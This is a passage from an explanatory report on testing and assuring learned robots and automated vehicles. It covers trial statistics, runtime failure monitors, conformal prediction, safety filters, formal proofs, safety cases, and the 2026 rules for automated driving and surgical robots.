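Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%. A standard test at the 5% significance level needs about 200 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 trials each, the worse policy scores higher in 13% of experiments, and the two tie in another 12%.

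Many of the robot experiments described earlier used 20 to 50 real attempts per condition, which is enough to detect large effects. Mazza and colleagues' policy grasped artificial bowel in 17 of 20 attempts, while two general-purpose models failed every time, and chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. The same policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts under changed conditions, but a gap at least that large would arise about 27% of the time even if the conditions made no difference. Yee and colleagues' three successes in four live rabbits are compatible with any success rate from 19% to 99%.

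Starting both policies from the same object positions can reduce the number of trials, because only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails help distinguish them. In the best case, where the better policy succeeds everywhere the worse one does, about 80 matched pairs are enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials if the two policies' failures are unrelated.

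Researchers can also stop early, but only under a rule chosen beforehand. If they apply the usual 5% test after each tenth of the planned trials and stop as soon as it shows a difference, they will find a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time.

A *sequential test* allows a laboratory to check the results after every trial. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a policy succeeds 90% of the time or only 80%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 after each success and by 0.1/0.2 after each failure, and accepts the policy if the score reaches 16 or rejects it if the score falls to 0.21. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of accepting an 80% policy and a 20% chance of rejecting a 90% one. The test ends early if the first three trials all fail or the first 24 all succeed. On average it takes roughly 50 trials if the true rate is 90% and 30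 if it is 80%, compared with 83 for a fixed-length test with the same error chances.

The time each trial takes often limits what a team can learn. Amazon's two parcel-picking methods missed 2.23% and 1.80% of picks. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 17,000 picks per method, or 28 hours for one robot at 600 picks an hour. On a laboratory arm that makes one pick every two minutes because a person must reset the scene, the same comparison would take more than 500 hours per method.

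## Monitors, safety filters and formal guarantees

Because testing can't show that a learned component almost never fails, engineers also try to limit the harm from failures. A *runtime monitor* watches the robot as it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. A *safety filter* replaces any proposed action that would take the robot outside a set of safe states. A formal proof shows in advance that the robot stays safe as long as its perception errors are within a stated bound.

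### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors, called out-of-distribution detectors, compare what the robot senses with data from normal operation. A network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the monitor raises an alarm if that list is too far from all the lists it has stored. This method assumes that the robot is likely to fail on unfamiliar images and to succeed on familiar ones.

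Ferreira and colleagues reject both parts of this assumption and propose judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs instead. Simulated tests by Agia support their view. Two robots had to close boxes whose dimensions differed from those in training, and their policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three monitors that looked for unfamiliar images raised false alarms in all of those successful attempts. A wrong output on a familiar image is more dangerous. If a detector reports an occupied crossing as empty in an ordinary, clear image, this kind of monitor has no basis for raising an alarm.

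### Watching the policy

Other monitors look for signs of failure in the robot's behaviour. Agia's Sentinel runs two detectors in parallel. The first, STAC, checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. At each decision, it samples many possible movements and compares their distribution with the one from the previous decision, over the period both cover. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. Comparing single movements would not work, because a policy may have two equally good ways round an obstacle.

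The second detector is a vision-language model that takes the task description, the time limit and the video so far, and classifies the robot as failing or not. It can catch a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures, while Sentinel caught 93% with a false alarm rate seven percentage points higher.

On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 26%. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer a query. Agia argues that failures to make progress rarely need an urgent response. That is reasonable for a stalled arm, but a car at 50 km/h travels 194 metres in 14 seconds.

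*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn of a failure before it is visible. One network scores the risk in the current camera image. Another predicts how the first network's internal description of the scene will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions, and ReAP scores that prediction too. A high score for either the image or the prediction raises an alarm. Unlike Sentinel, ReAP needs recordings of failures for training.

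False-alarm rates are comparable only if they cover the same period. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the rate as the probability of at least one alarm during a successful run. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check would have a 39% chance of at least one over 50 independent checks.

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with several other monitors on a simulated arm controlled by the π0 model. Diff-DAgger measures how poorly the proposed actions fit the policy's training objective, SAFE uses the policy's internal signals, and FIPER combines how unfamiliar the images are with the spread of possible actions. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published detection counts and accuracies.

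| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12.0% before the failure began |
| STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before |
| SAFE (LSTM version) | 90% | 16% | 5.7% after |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |

Diff-DAgger catches almost every failure because it raises an alarm in almost every run. ReAP is the only monitor in the table that warns early on average without many false alarms, but it misses more than a fifth of failures. ReAP's developers ran the comparison. The timings are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

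Results also vary widely between policies and tasks. STAC's false-alarm rate was only about 6% in Agia's box-closing tests. When OpenVLA replaced π0 as the policy, ReAP at one threshold setting caught 62 of 75 failures but raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. On tasks left out of its training, ReAP's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes) fell from 0.77 to 0.68. Random guessing would score 0.5.

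### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm can prevent a failure only if the robot still has a response that works. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long such a response remains available. They saved the state of a simulated robot arm at regular intervals, then restarted it several times from each saved point. In each restart, the policy either continued immediately or resumed after a scripted recovery in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and backed away. A saved point counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

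Of the 66 failures examined of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, only 14 had any recoverable point when the policy continued, and 34 did when the scripted recovery was also available. In the other 32, neither response would have met the standard at any saved point, however early the alarm. With both responses available, the median last recoverable point was step 64 of 220. A monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has stopped moving did so at step 133 on average. By then the arm may, for example, have dropped a block out of easy reach.

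The recovery script isn't always helpful. With a deliberately weakened policy, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

A late alarm can still save time by ending a hopeless attempt, but false alarms waste time. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' cost model, resetting the scene costs as much as ten typical successful runs. Per 1,000 attempts, the figures for the gripper monitor work out as follows:

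1. About 137 attempts fail. The monitor catches 121 of them and saves 87 steps each time, worth 0.09 resets. The total saving is about 11 resets.
2. Each false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start a task again that it would have completed. Nine false alarms cancel the saving.
3. The monitor raises about 63 false alarms, at a cost of 78 resets.

Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. This result depends on the failures doing no damage, as all of them were simulated runs that hit the time limit. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the gripper monitor's alarms came in time to prevent it, that monitor's break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable.

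The time limit also distorts detection scores. Every failed run lasted 220 steps, so a monitor that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The gripper monitor had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.979 on complete runs, but 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only the early part of each run. A high score on complete runs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor warns in time. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead trains a detector to identify when a failure begins.

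### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. It has four steps:

1. Collect N calibration cases and give each a score that is higher the more wrong the component was.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate ε.
3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
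4. For a new case with score U, the guarantee is P(U ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε.

For example, a robot's detector might draw boxes around furniture, with each room scored by how far the boxes would have to grow to cover all the furniture in it. Suppose nine rooms give scores of 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35, 50 and 90 cm. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score (⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8), which is 50 cm. If the robot enlarges every box by 50 cm, the boxes will cover all the furniture in a tenth room with at least 80% probability.

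This is because the new room is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and its score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two. The argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Ten rooms picked at random from one office building are exchangeable, unlike nine offices followed by a glass-walled showroom.

The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets and new rooms. With just nine calibration rooms, there is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 57%. Because the guarantee also averages over kinds of rooms, all the failures could occur in rooms with glass tables, just as a detector with well-calibrated confidence can make all its errors in fog.

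Guaranteeing a very small error rate requires a lot of data. If ε is less than 1/(N + 1), the score needed in step 3 is beyond the last one, so no finite threshold exists. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. For the same reason, the ten successful runs that Agia used to set STAC's threshold on the real robot cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

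Alarm thresholds carry over poorly to cases that differ from the data used to set them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used validation data to set a SAFE-style monitor to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On held-out tasks, the false-alarm rate was 26.5%.

### Allowing for where the robot goes

A robot can break exchangeability by moving, because its planner may steer it away from the typical positions where engineers calibrated its detector and into unusual ones where the detector makes larger errors. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) address this by treating each room as one case and scoring it by the worst error from any of 400 sampled positions. A threshold based on these scores covers all the sampled positions at once, whichever path the robot takes between them.

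In one study, researchers calibrated an object detector on 400 simulated rooms containing chairs, allowing an error rate of 15% per room. They used a stricter form of the guarantee, which holds with 99% confidence for the particular calibration set. To meet it, they had to enlarge the detector's bounding boxes by 75 cm on every side. A version that averaged the error over positions enlarged the boxes by only 5 cm, but it exceeded the permitted rate of missed obstacles at every setting they tested.

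Boxes this large could block the robot's way, so the software combines views and keeps an area marked as occupied only if a box has covered it in every view so far. This is valid while the guarantee holds, because the boxes in every view then cover the real obstacle. But if the guarantee fails in a particular room, a single bad view can permanently remove part of a chair from the map.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the four-legged robot hit nothing. In 30 arrangements of real chairs, it stayed safe in 90% of runs, while the version with averaged errors hit a chair in half of its runs. When its speed was raised from 0.4 to 1.5 m/s, the robot collided in three of 15 runs. That is 20%, above the permitted 15%, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would collide in three or more of 15 runs about 40% of the time. The robot's caution also makes it less likely to reach its goal, and at the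 higher speed it got there in only eight of the 15 runs.

The guarantee covers shifts in position but not in the kind of room. Mei and colleagues calibrated in simulation and used depth measurements to limit the difference from reality, but they still assume that real rooms come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The method also requires obstacles to stand still, so it does not apply to pedestrians, and an error rate of 15% per room would be far too high for a car.

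### Safety filters

A safety filter checks actions instead of perception. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not hit people. Engineers can turn this requirement into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by laser.

A robot moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/2a = 10 metres to stop. With a 1-metre margin, the filter applies the brakes when the obstacle appears to be 11 metres away. If that distance estimate is correct, the robot stops 1 metre from the obstacle.

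Now let the perception software judge the obstacle to be 3 metres further away than it is. The filter still brakes at an apparent 11 metres, but the true distance is 8. The robot hits the obstacle at

√(v² − 2ad) = √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8) = 4.5 m/s

although the filter obeyed its rule exactly. In general the impact speed is √(2a(e − m)), where e is the error in distance and m is the margin. The original speed cancels out, as long as the robot starts braking before it reaches the obstacle. A margin of 3 metres would have been enough here, but no margin helps if the detector misses the obstacle completely. The filter then never brakes, and the robot hits the obstacle at the full 10 m/s.

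The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to whole controllers. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the robot. A switch hands over to a simple controller that engineers can verify before the robot leaves the states from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Engineers can therefore use a policy they can't verify. The design assumes that the switch has the correct state of the robot and its surroundings, and that the simple controller can keep the robot safe from there. The second assumption is doubtful for a car on a freeway if the simple controller can only stop the car.

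An abrupt switch can make a robot jerk between two controllers. *Control barrier functions* intervene gradually. Engineers define a function h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For braking, this can be

h = d − v²/2a − m

where d is the distance to the obstacle. The filter then permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a robot that starts with h above zero stays there. Among the permitted actions, the filter usually picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

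With α = 1 per second and the same robot, the rule requires no braking when the obstacle is 21 metres away, at least 2.5 m/s² at 16 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 11. If the obstacle appears to be 16 metres away but is really at 13, the robot may brake at 2.5 m/s² when it needs 4, and can still hit the obstacle at up to 4.5 m/s.

The mathematics of a control barrier function is exact, but d, v and a have to be measured or estimated. A wrong value for braking, for example on snow, makes the filter fail just as a wrong distance does. Engineers can build a known limit on the perception error into the filter, as Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) do with measurement-robust control barrier functions, but that limit must be reliable.

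### Proofs about an aircraft on a runway

A *perception contract* states how far a perception component's output may be from the truth. Engineers can then prove that the robot is safe whenever the component meets the contract, without analysing how the component works.

A simplified aircraft steering along a runway shows how this works. Let p be its distance from the centre line, with the edge of the runway at 10 metres. A network estimates the distance with an error e, and at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated distance, where k is between 0 and 1:

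next p = p − k(p + e) = (1 − k)p − ke

If the error is never larger than E, the next distance is at most (1 − k) × |p| + kE. The aircraft therefore stays on the runway as long as E is no more than 10 metres, and over time its distance from the centre line falls to E or less, or gets arbitrarily close to E. Even a 10-metre error is tolerable because the network still can't place an aircraft at the runway's edge on the wrong side of the centre line.

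The proof's guarantee no longer holds after a single violation. If the aircraft is 9 metres to the right and the network estimates that it is 5 metres to the left, a controller with k = 0.5 moves it 2.5 metres further right and off the runway.

The real problem is harder, because the error depends on the image. TaxiNet is a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a camera on its wing. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) examined such a network together with its steering. Checking every possible image is infeasible, and most combinations of pixels look nothing like a runway. They therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce plausible runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few numbers that represent other variation. Joining the generator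 to the controller gives a network with only a few inputs, which existing verification tools can handle. The proof then proceeds in steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate limits on the steering commands that the joined network can produce.
3. Use those limits and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat, and check whether any reachable cell is off the runway.

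Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre line. Their proof covers whatever errors the network makes on images that the generator can produce, rather than assuming a single error bound in metres. It doesn't cover other images, which could include a runway with patches of snow or a long shadow across the centre line if the generator never produces them. They also measured how well the generator covers plausible images, which provides evidence of coverage but doesn't prove it.

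Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, instead start from the safety requirement and derive a simple approximation of the perception component with which the whole system is provably safe. They then measure how closely the real network matches this approximation. The method shows engineers which errors matter, but the match is again measured, not proved.

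Mei and colleagues object that neither approach guarantees anything about new environments. They also criticise perception contracts learned from data for ignoring how a robot's movements change what it sees. Their conformal method partly addresses both problems, but it supports a weaker claim, because a proof that uses an error bound valid in 85% of rooms covers only those rooms.

### Sharing the same mistaken view

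The braking filter, the Simplex switch and the runway controller all use an estimate of where things are. If that estimate comes from the same learned component that the policy uses, one error can cause both the policy and its safeguard to fail. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors often assume that perception is reliable. ReAP is separate from the policy it monitors but uses the same cameras, so a pedestrian hidden by glare is invisible to both.

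A monitor can use a second sensor to check the first, for example by raising an alarm if a camera's and a lidar's estimates of the distance to an obstacle differ by more than a metre. In the braking example, the filter could use the shorter distance, so a 3-metre error in the camera's estimate would do no harm as long as the lidar was right. But disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong, and a filter that always uses the shorter distance will respond to false alarms from both.

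Two sensors that fail for the same reason produce a *common-cause failure*. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same one in 10,000. But suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as fog. The joint rate is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

or about one in 930. The second sensor reduces misses by a factor of nine instead of 100, and a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. The figure of a tenth is invented, and the real share is hard to measure because joint misses are rare. Confirming with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 1,000 obstacles takes about 3,000 obstacles without one.

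How much a backup helps therefore depends on how much it differs from the main system. Ferreira and colleagues argue that backup sensors help with hardware faults but not with familiar objects that look unusual, such as an overturned truck. Their argument is convincing if the backup feeds another network trained on similar examples, but less so for a lidar rule that only checks whether something solid is in the way, because the rule doesn't need to recognise a truck. The landing switches on Amazon's earlier drone differed even more, because they worked by touch.

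Simple checks are also easier to verify, but they use less information about the scene. Ferreira and colleagues warn that safety rules based on raw sensor data can be too conservative or even unusable. A rule based on laser data may trigger braking for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam as readily as for a child. Engineers then face pressure to relax the rule, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay.

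The crash in Tempe shows how little time such a rule may leave for braking. A check for solid objects in the lane would not have depended on whether the software classed the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle. She was first partly in the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 28 metres away and needed 26 metres to stop. The rule could therefore have prevented the collision only if full braking had begun at once. During Uber's delay, the car would have travelled another 19 metres.

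## Safety cases and the rules that require them

Tests, monitors and proofs each cover part of a robot's risk and rely on assumptions that may be wrong. A safety case combines them into one argument that the whole system is acceptably safe for its use. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the car industry guidelines body MISRA, notes that the car safety standard ISO 26262 already requires a safety case argument. Learned components make this argument harder to write because they have no full specification.

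### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts:

- A **claim** is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this robot injures a pedestrian no more than once per 100,000 km".
- **Evidence** consists of test results, analyses, inspections and operating records.
- The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that people can check.
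- **Assumptions** are statements that the argument depends on but does not establish, such as how often the robot meets people.

The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) lists the evidence it expects for a low-speed automated vehicle: a definition of the vehicle and its operation, an analysis of the dangers, test results, and proof of proper safety management. The safety case must also include an argument for why this evidence is complete enough, because even excellent test results could leave out a critical situation.

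### A short case for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run a 50 kg delivery robot on pavements at up to 2 m/s, using a learned detector to find people in its camera images. The figures below are invented to illustrate how a general goal becomes a requirement engineers can test.

1. The main claim is that the robot injures a pedestrian no more than once per 100,000 km.
2. The robot meets someone in its path ten times per kilometre, or a million times in that distance.
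3. When the detector misses someone, a separate laser scanner stops the robot in time in 99% of cases. One in ten of the remaining collisions causes an injury.
4. One miss in 1,000 therefore leads to an injury, so the detector may miss 1,000 people in a million encounters, or one in 1,000.
5. With a delay of half a second and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres to stop. Allowing another metre as a margin, the detector has missed a person if it has not reported them by the time they are 3 metres away.
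6. In 3,000 randomly sampled encounters, or about 300 km of driving, the detector misses nobody. This supports a miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

The case depends on five premises: the company knows the hazards, the requirement for the detector is sufficient, the evidence shows that the detector meets it, the robot stays within its operational design domain, and the company controls changes. If any premise is false, the main claim may be false too.

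### Hazards and requirements

The company can't show that its list of hazards is complete. Suppose the robot drives between a woman and her dog and trips her with the lead. The detector found both of them, so the encounter doesn't count as a missed detection, but the woman is injured. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls such surroundings an open context, meaning that nobody can specify them fully and that they contain unknown or even unknowable conditions.

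A good reply is that the robot's low energy limits the harm from hazards the company has not thought of. At full speed the robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 1,900 times as much. Most collisions with the robot will therefore be mild, whatever causes them. But the robot could still cause harm without hitting anyone, for example by blocking a narrow pavement and forcing a wheelchair user into traffic. The company also needs to record every injury in service, including those in which the detector worked. A car maker cannot argue from low energy, so the premise is much weaker for a car.

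The requirement can also be wrong. One miss in 1,000 is an average over everyone the robot meets. If wheelchair users make up one in 200 encounters, a detector that misses a fifth of them but detects everyone else meets the requirement exactly. Zheng and colleagues explain that a better requirement is hard to write because a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels have no meaning that a requirement could refer to. Engineers have to choose categories between these two levels.

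The company can respond with separate requirements for wheelchair users, children and people lying on the ground. Testing 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users would take about 60,000 km of ordinary driving, so the company would have to stage most of them. It can also rely on a backup that doesn't need categories. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (University of York, 2018), Simon Burton, then at the car supplier Bosch, recommends combining different sensors with both learned and conventional algorithms. He also recommends plausibility checks, such as checking that a pedestrian in the centre of one image doesn't vanish from the next. These measures protect people the requirements leave out, as long as the detector and the backup don't fail for the same reason.

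### Evidence, conditions and changes

Tests can miss rare failures, and the people who collect evidence for a safety case usually want the robot approved. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service must be safe and did not look hard enough for hazards.

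Independent reviewers are the main remedy, particularly if they can ask for new tests. The company should also state in advance which results would refute each claim. For the delivery robot, this means choosing the 3,000 encounters at random before anyone knows how the detector performs on them.

The fourth premise is that the robot stays within its domain, such as the pavements of one city, by day and without snow. To do so, it must notice when conditions change. If it checks for fog with its camera, the fog may impair both the detector and the check. Rueß and Burton add that the domain can shift over time, as when electric scooters become common on pavements where the company tested the robot among pedestrians.

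The robot can check much of its domain without the camera, using a map, a clock and a weather service. It can also usually stop and wait, which a car on a freeway can't do safely. The robot can't do this safely while crossing a road, and an 8-metre road takes it four seconds to cross, so it should check conditions before it leaves the kerb. To detect slow changes like the scooters, people need to compare the robot's recent encounters with those in the test.

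Updates can make the last premise false. Retraining the detector to find more wheelchair users may make it worse at finding children. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. The recall query on Waymo's school bus repair tests this premise in practice.

The delivery company can repeat its whole test after every update, since twenty robots that each cover 15 km a day would complete 300 km in a day. But its safety case must also report the versions that fail, because the more versions engineers test, the more likely it is that one passes by chance. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If engineers try 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 51%.

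All five replies depend on information gathered in service, and Burton concludes that a perfect argument is never possible at design time. A safety case is therefore much more useful as a list of statements to keep checking than as a certificate that the company files away before launch.

### What the standards add

The standards deal with different parts of this argument:

| Standard | Subject | What it would add for the detector |
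|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | What happens if the camera breaks or the program crashes |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault | Conditions, such as low sun, in which a working detector misses people |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the training data and the network, and checks on both |
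| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for an autonomous product | Topics the case must cover, and measures that show whether its claims still hold |
| AMLAS (2021) | Learned components | A step-by-step argument from the safety requirement to the deployed network |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Protective stops, speed limits and limits on contact force |

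The first three apply to road vehicles, so they would not cover the delivery company, though it could borrow their methods. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for self-driving cars. UL 4600 helps fill the gap with a safety case that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. ISO 5083 adds guidance on designing, verifying and validating the whole driving system.

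UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a technology. A company can therefore follow it and still choose a safety claim that is too weak. The standard's advantage is that reviewers can see which claim the company chose.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the delivery robot, the company would have to justify its claim that the training images include enough wheelchair users. AMLAS takes the requirement of one miss in 1,000 from the analysis of the whole robot, so following the method can't correct a flawed requirement.

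ISO 10218 suggests a different strategy, in which a factory can let a learned policy move an arm while a conventional scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes near. The policy then has to do its task well, but the argument that people are safe depends on the scanner. This works less well when the robot has to touch people or work beside them.

Newer standards work addresses learned components that perform the safety function themselves. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses this use of AI but sets no requirements, and a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. ISO also began a separate project, ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, such as humanoids. An emergency stop usually cuts the power, which would make such a robot fall, possibly onto someone nearby.

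### Is a better average enough?

A safety case needs a top-level claim, and people disagree about what it should be. One candidate is a *positive risk balance*, meaning the robot causes less harm than human drivers do on average. This claim is about the injuries and deaths people want to prevent, and companies can compare it with real records.

Philip Koopman, whose account of the Cruise crash appears above, and others object that an average can hide two problems. The first is that risk may shift onto one group. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers injure 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians, while a robotaxi fleet injures 30 occupants and 15 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 55%, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the service, are injured 50% more often.

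The second is reckless behaviour. A driver who speeds through a red light breaks the law even if nobody is crossing, and ten years without a crash is no defence. Koopman thinks a company likewise should not be able to use its fleet's good average safety record to excuse such behaviour by one of its cars.

The main claim in Waymo's published safety case approach is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo judges that claim by several criteria instead of a single crash rate. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. A release could therefore fail on its driving behaviour even if the company predicted fewer crashes overall.

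The remaining disagreement is largely about who decides whether a system is safe enough to release. Waymo sets its own thresholds and applies them to its own releases. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, wants independent checks against published standards. Waymo knows its system best, but delays cost it money, which is a strong reason for outside review.

Before release, a company can only forecast its car's fatality rate, but it can already test whether the car stops at red lights and detects children as reliably as adults. Limits on behaviour and on the risk to each group are therefore most useful before release, and the average fatality rate becomes more informative as the cars drive more miles.

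### The law on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved two related texts. One is a global technical regulation for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. A formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. This is later than the roughly one month expected in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

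Both texts make the safety case central. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists the other main duties: a safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads; and monitoring after release. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these elements than on pass/fail tests. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that no single validation method is sufficient.

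The draft UN rules do not settle the dispute over averages. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This requirement applies to how the car behaves, so a good average would not excuse a violation. But the draft contains no numerical performance limits. Authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or further tests, so the strictness of the rules will depend on how well authorities question a company's safety case.

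Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would not normally cover a delivery robot on the pavement.

In the EU, that robot would probably count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after sale. A company may avoid the question by using a conventional scanner for the safety function.

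The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. EU approval rules for driverless cars already require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and a later amendment to those rules adds specifications for automated valet parking.

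The US has no equivalent federal requirement. NHTSA invited comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and the US delegation supported the draft's adoption. The law firm Covington explains in *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) that the text will bind US companies only if NHTSA makes its own rule. Sidley, another law firm, thought in March that NHTSA would almost certainly not do so.

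Existing federal standards mostly concern the vehicle's equipment. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive, though the brakes would still have to stop the car within a set distance. NHTSA, as quoted by Covington, called it "an independent question" whether the software applies the brakes at the right moment. That month it also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles, after safety advocates called it too weak and industry comments suggested that few companies would join. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving, was still before Congress at midyear.

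For now, federal regulators act mainly after something goes wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. California also requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before they test or deploy driverless cars, and the department can suspend the permit, as it did with Cruise. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can also issue a notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law, so bad driving can be documented even when nobody crashes.

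### Updates and robots in surgery

US medical regulation deals with the fifth premise, change control, more directly. The manufacturer of a learned device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, describing future changes, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan might cover retraining an anatomy-labelling network on more images, but it would not cover letting the network guide a cut, because that would change the device's use.

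SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, calls the FDA's guidance on these plans an important step forward. It also warns that the measures used to validate medical AI often correlate poorly with patients' outcomes. A plan that allows every update with a better image score could therefore allow one that leads to worse operations.

In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots, covering topics such as delay, control of the instruments, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The agency wants to finish it within 12 months, along with guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Industry and patient groups have asked for changes, including answers on animal testing and the evaluation of simulations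 (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). Those answers matter for learned surgical robots because nearly all the evidence about these robots comes from animals, organs and models.

The FDA is still gathering views on autonomous medical robots. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a public workshop on 2 and 3 December about the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated robots.

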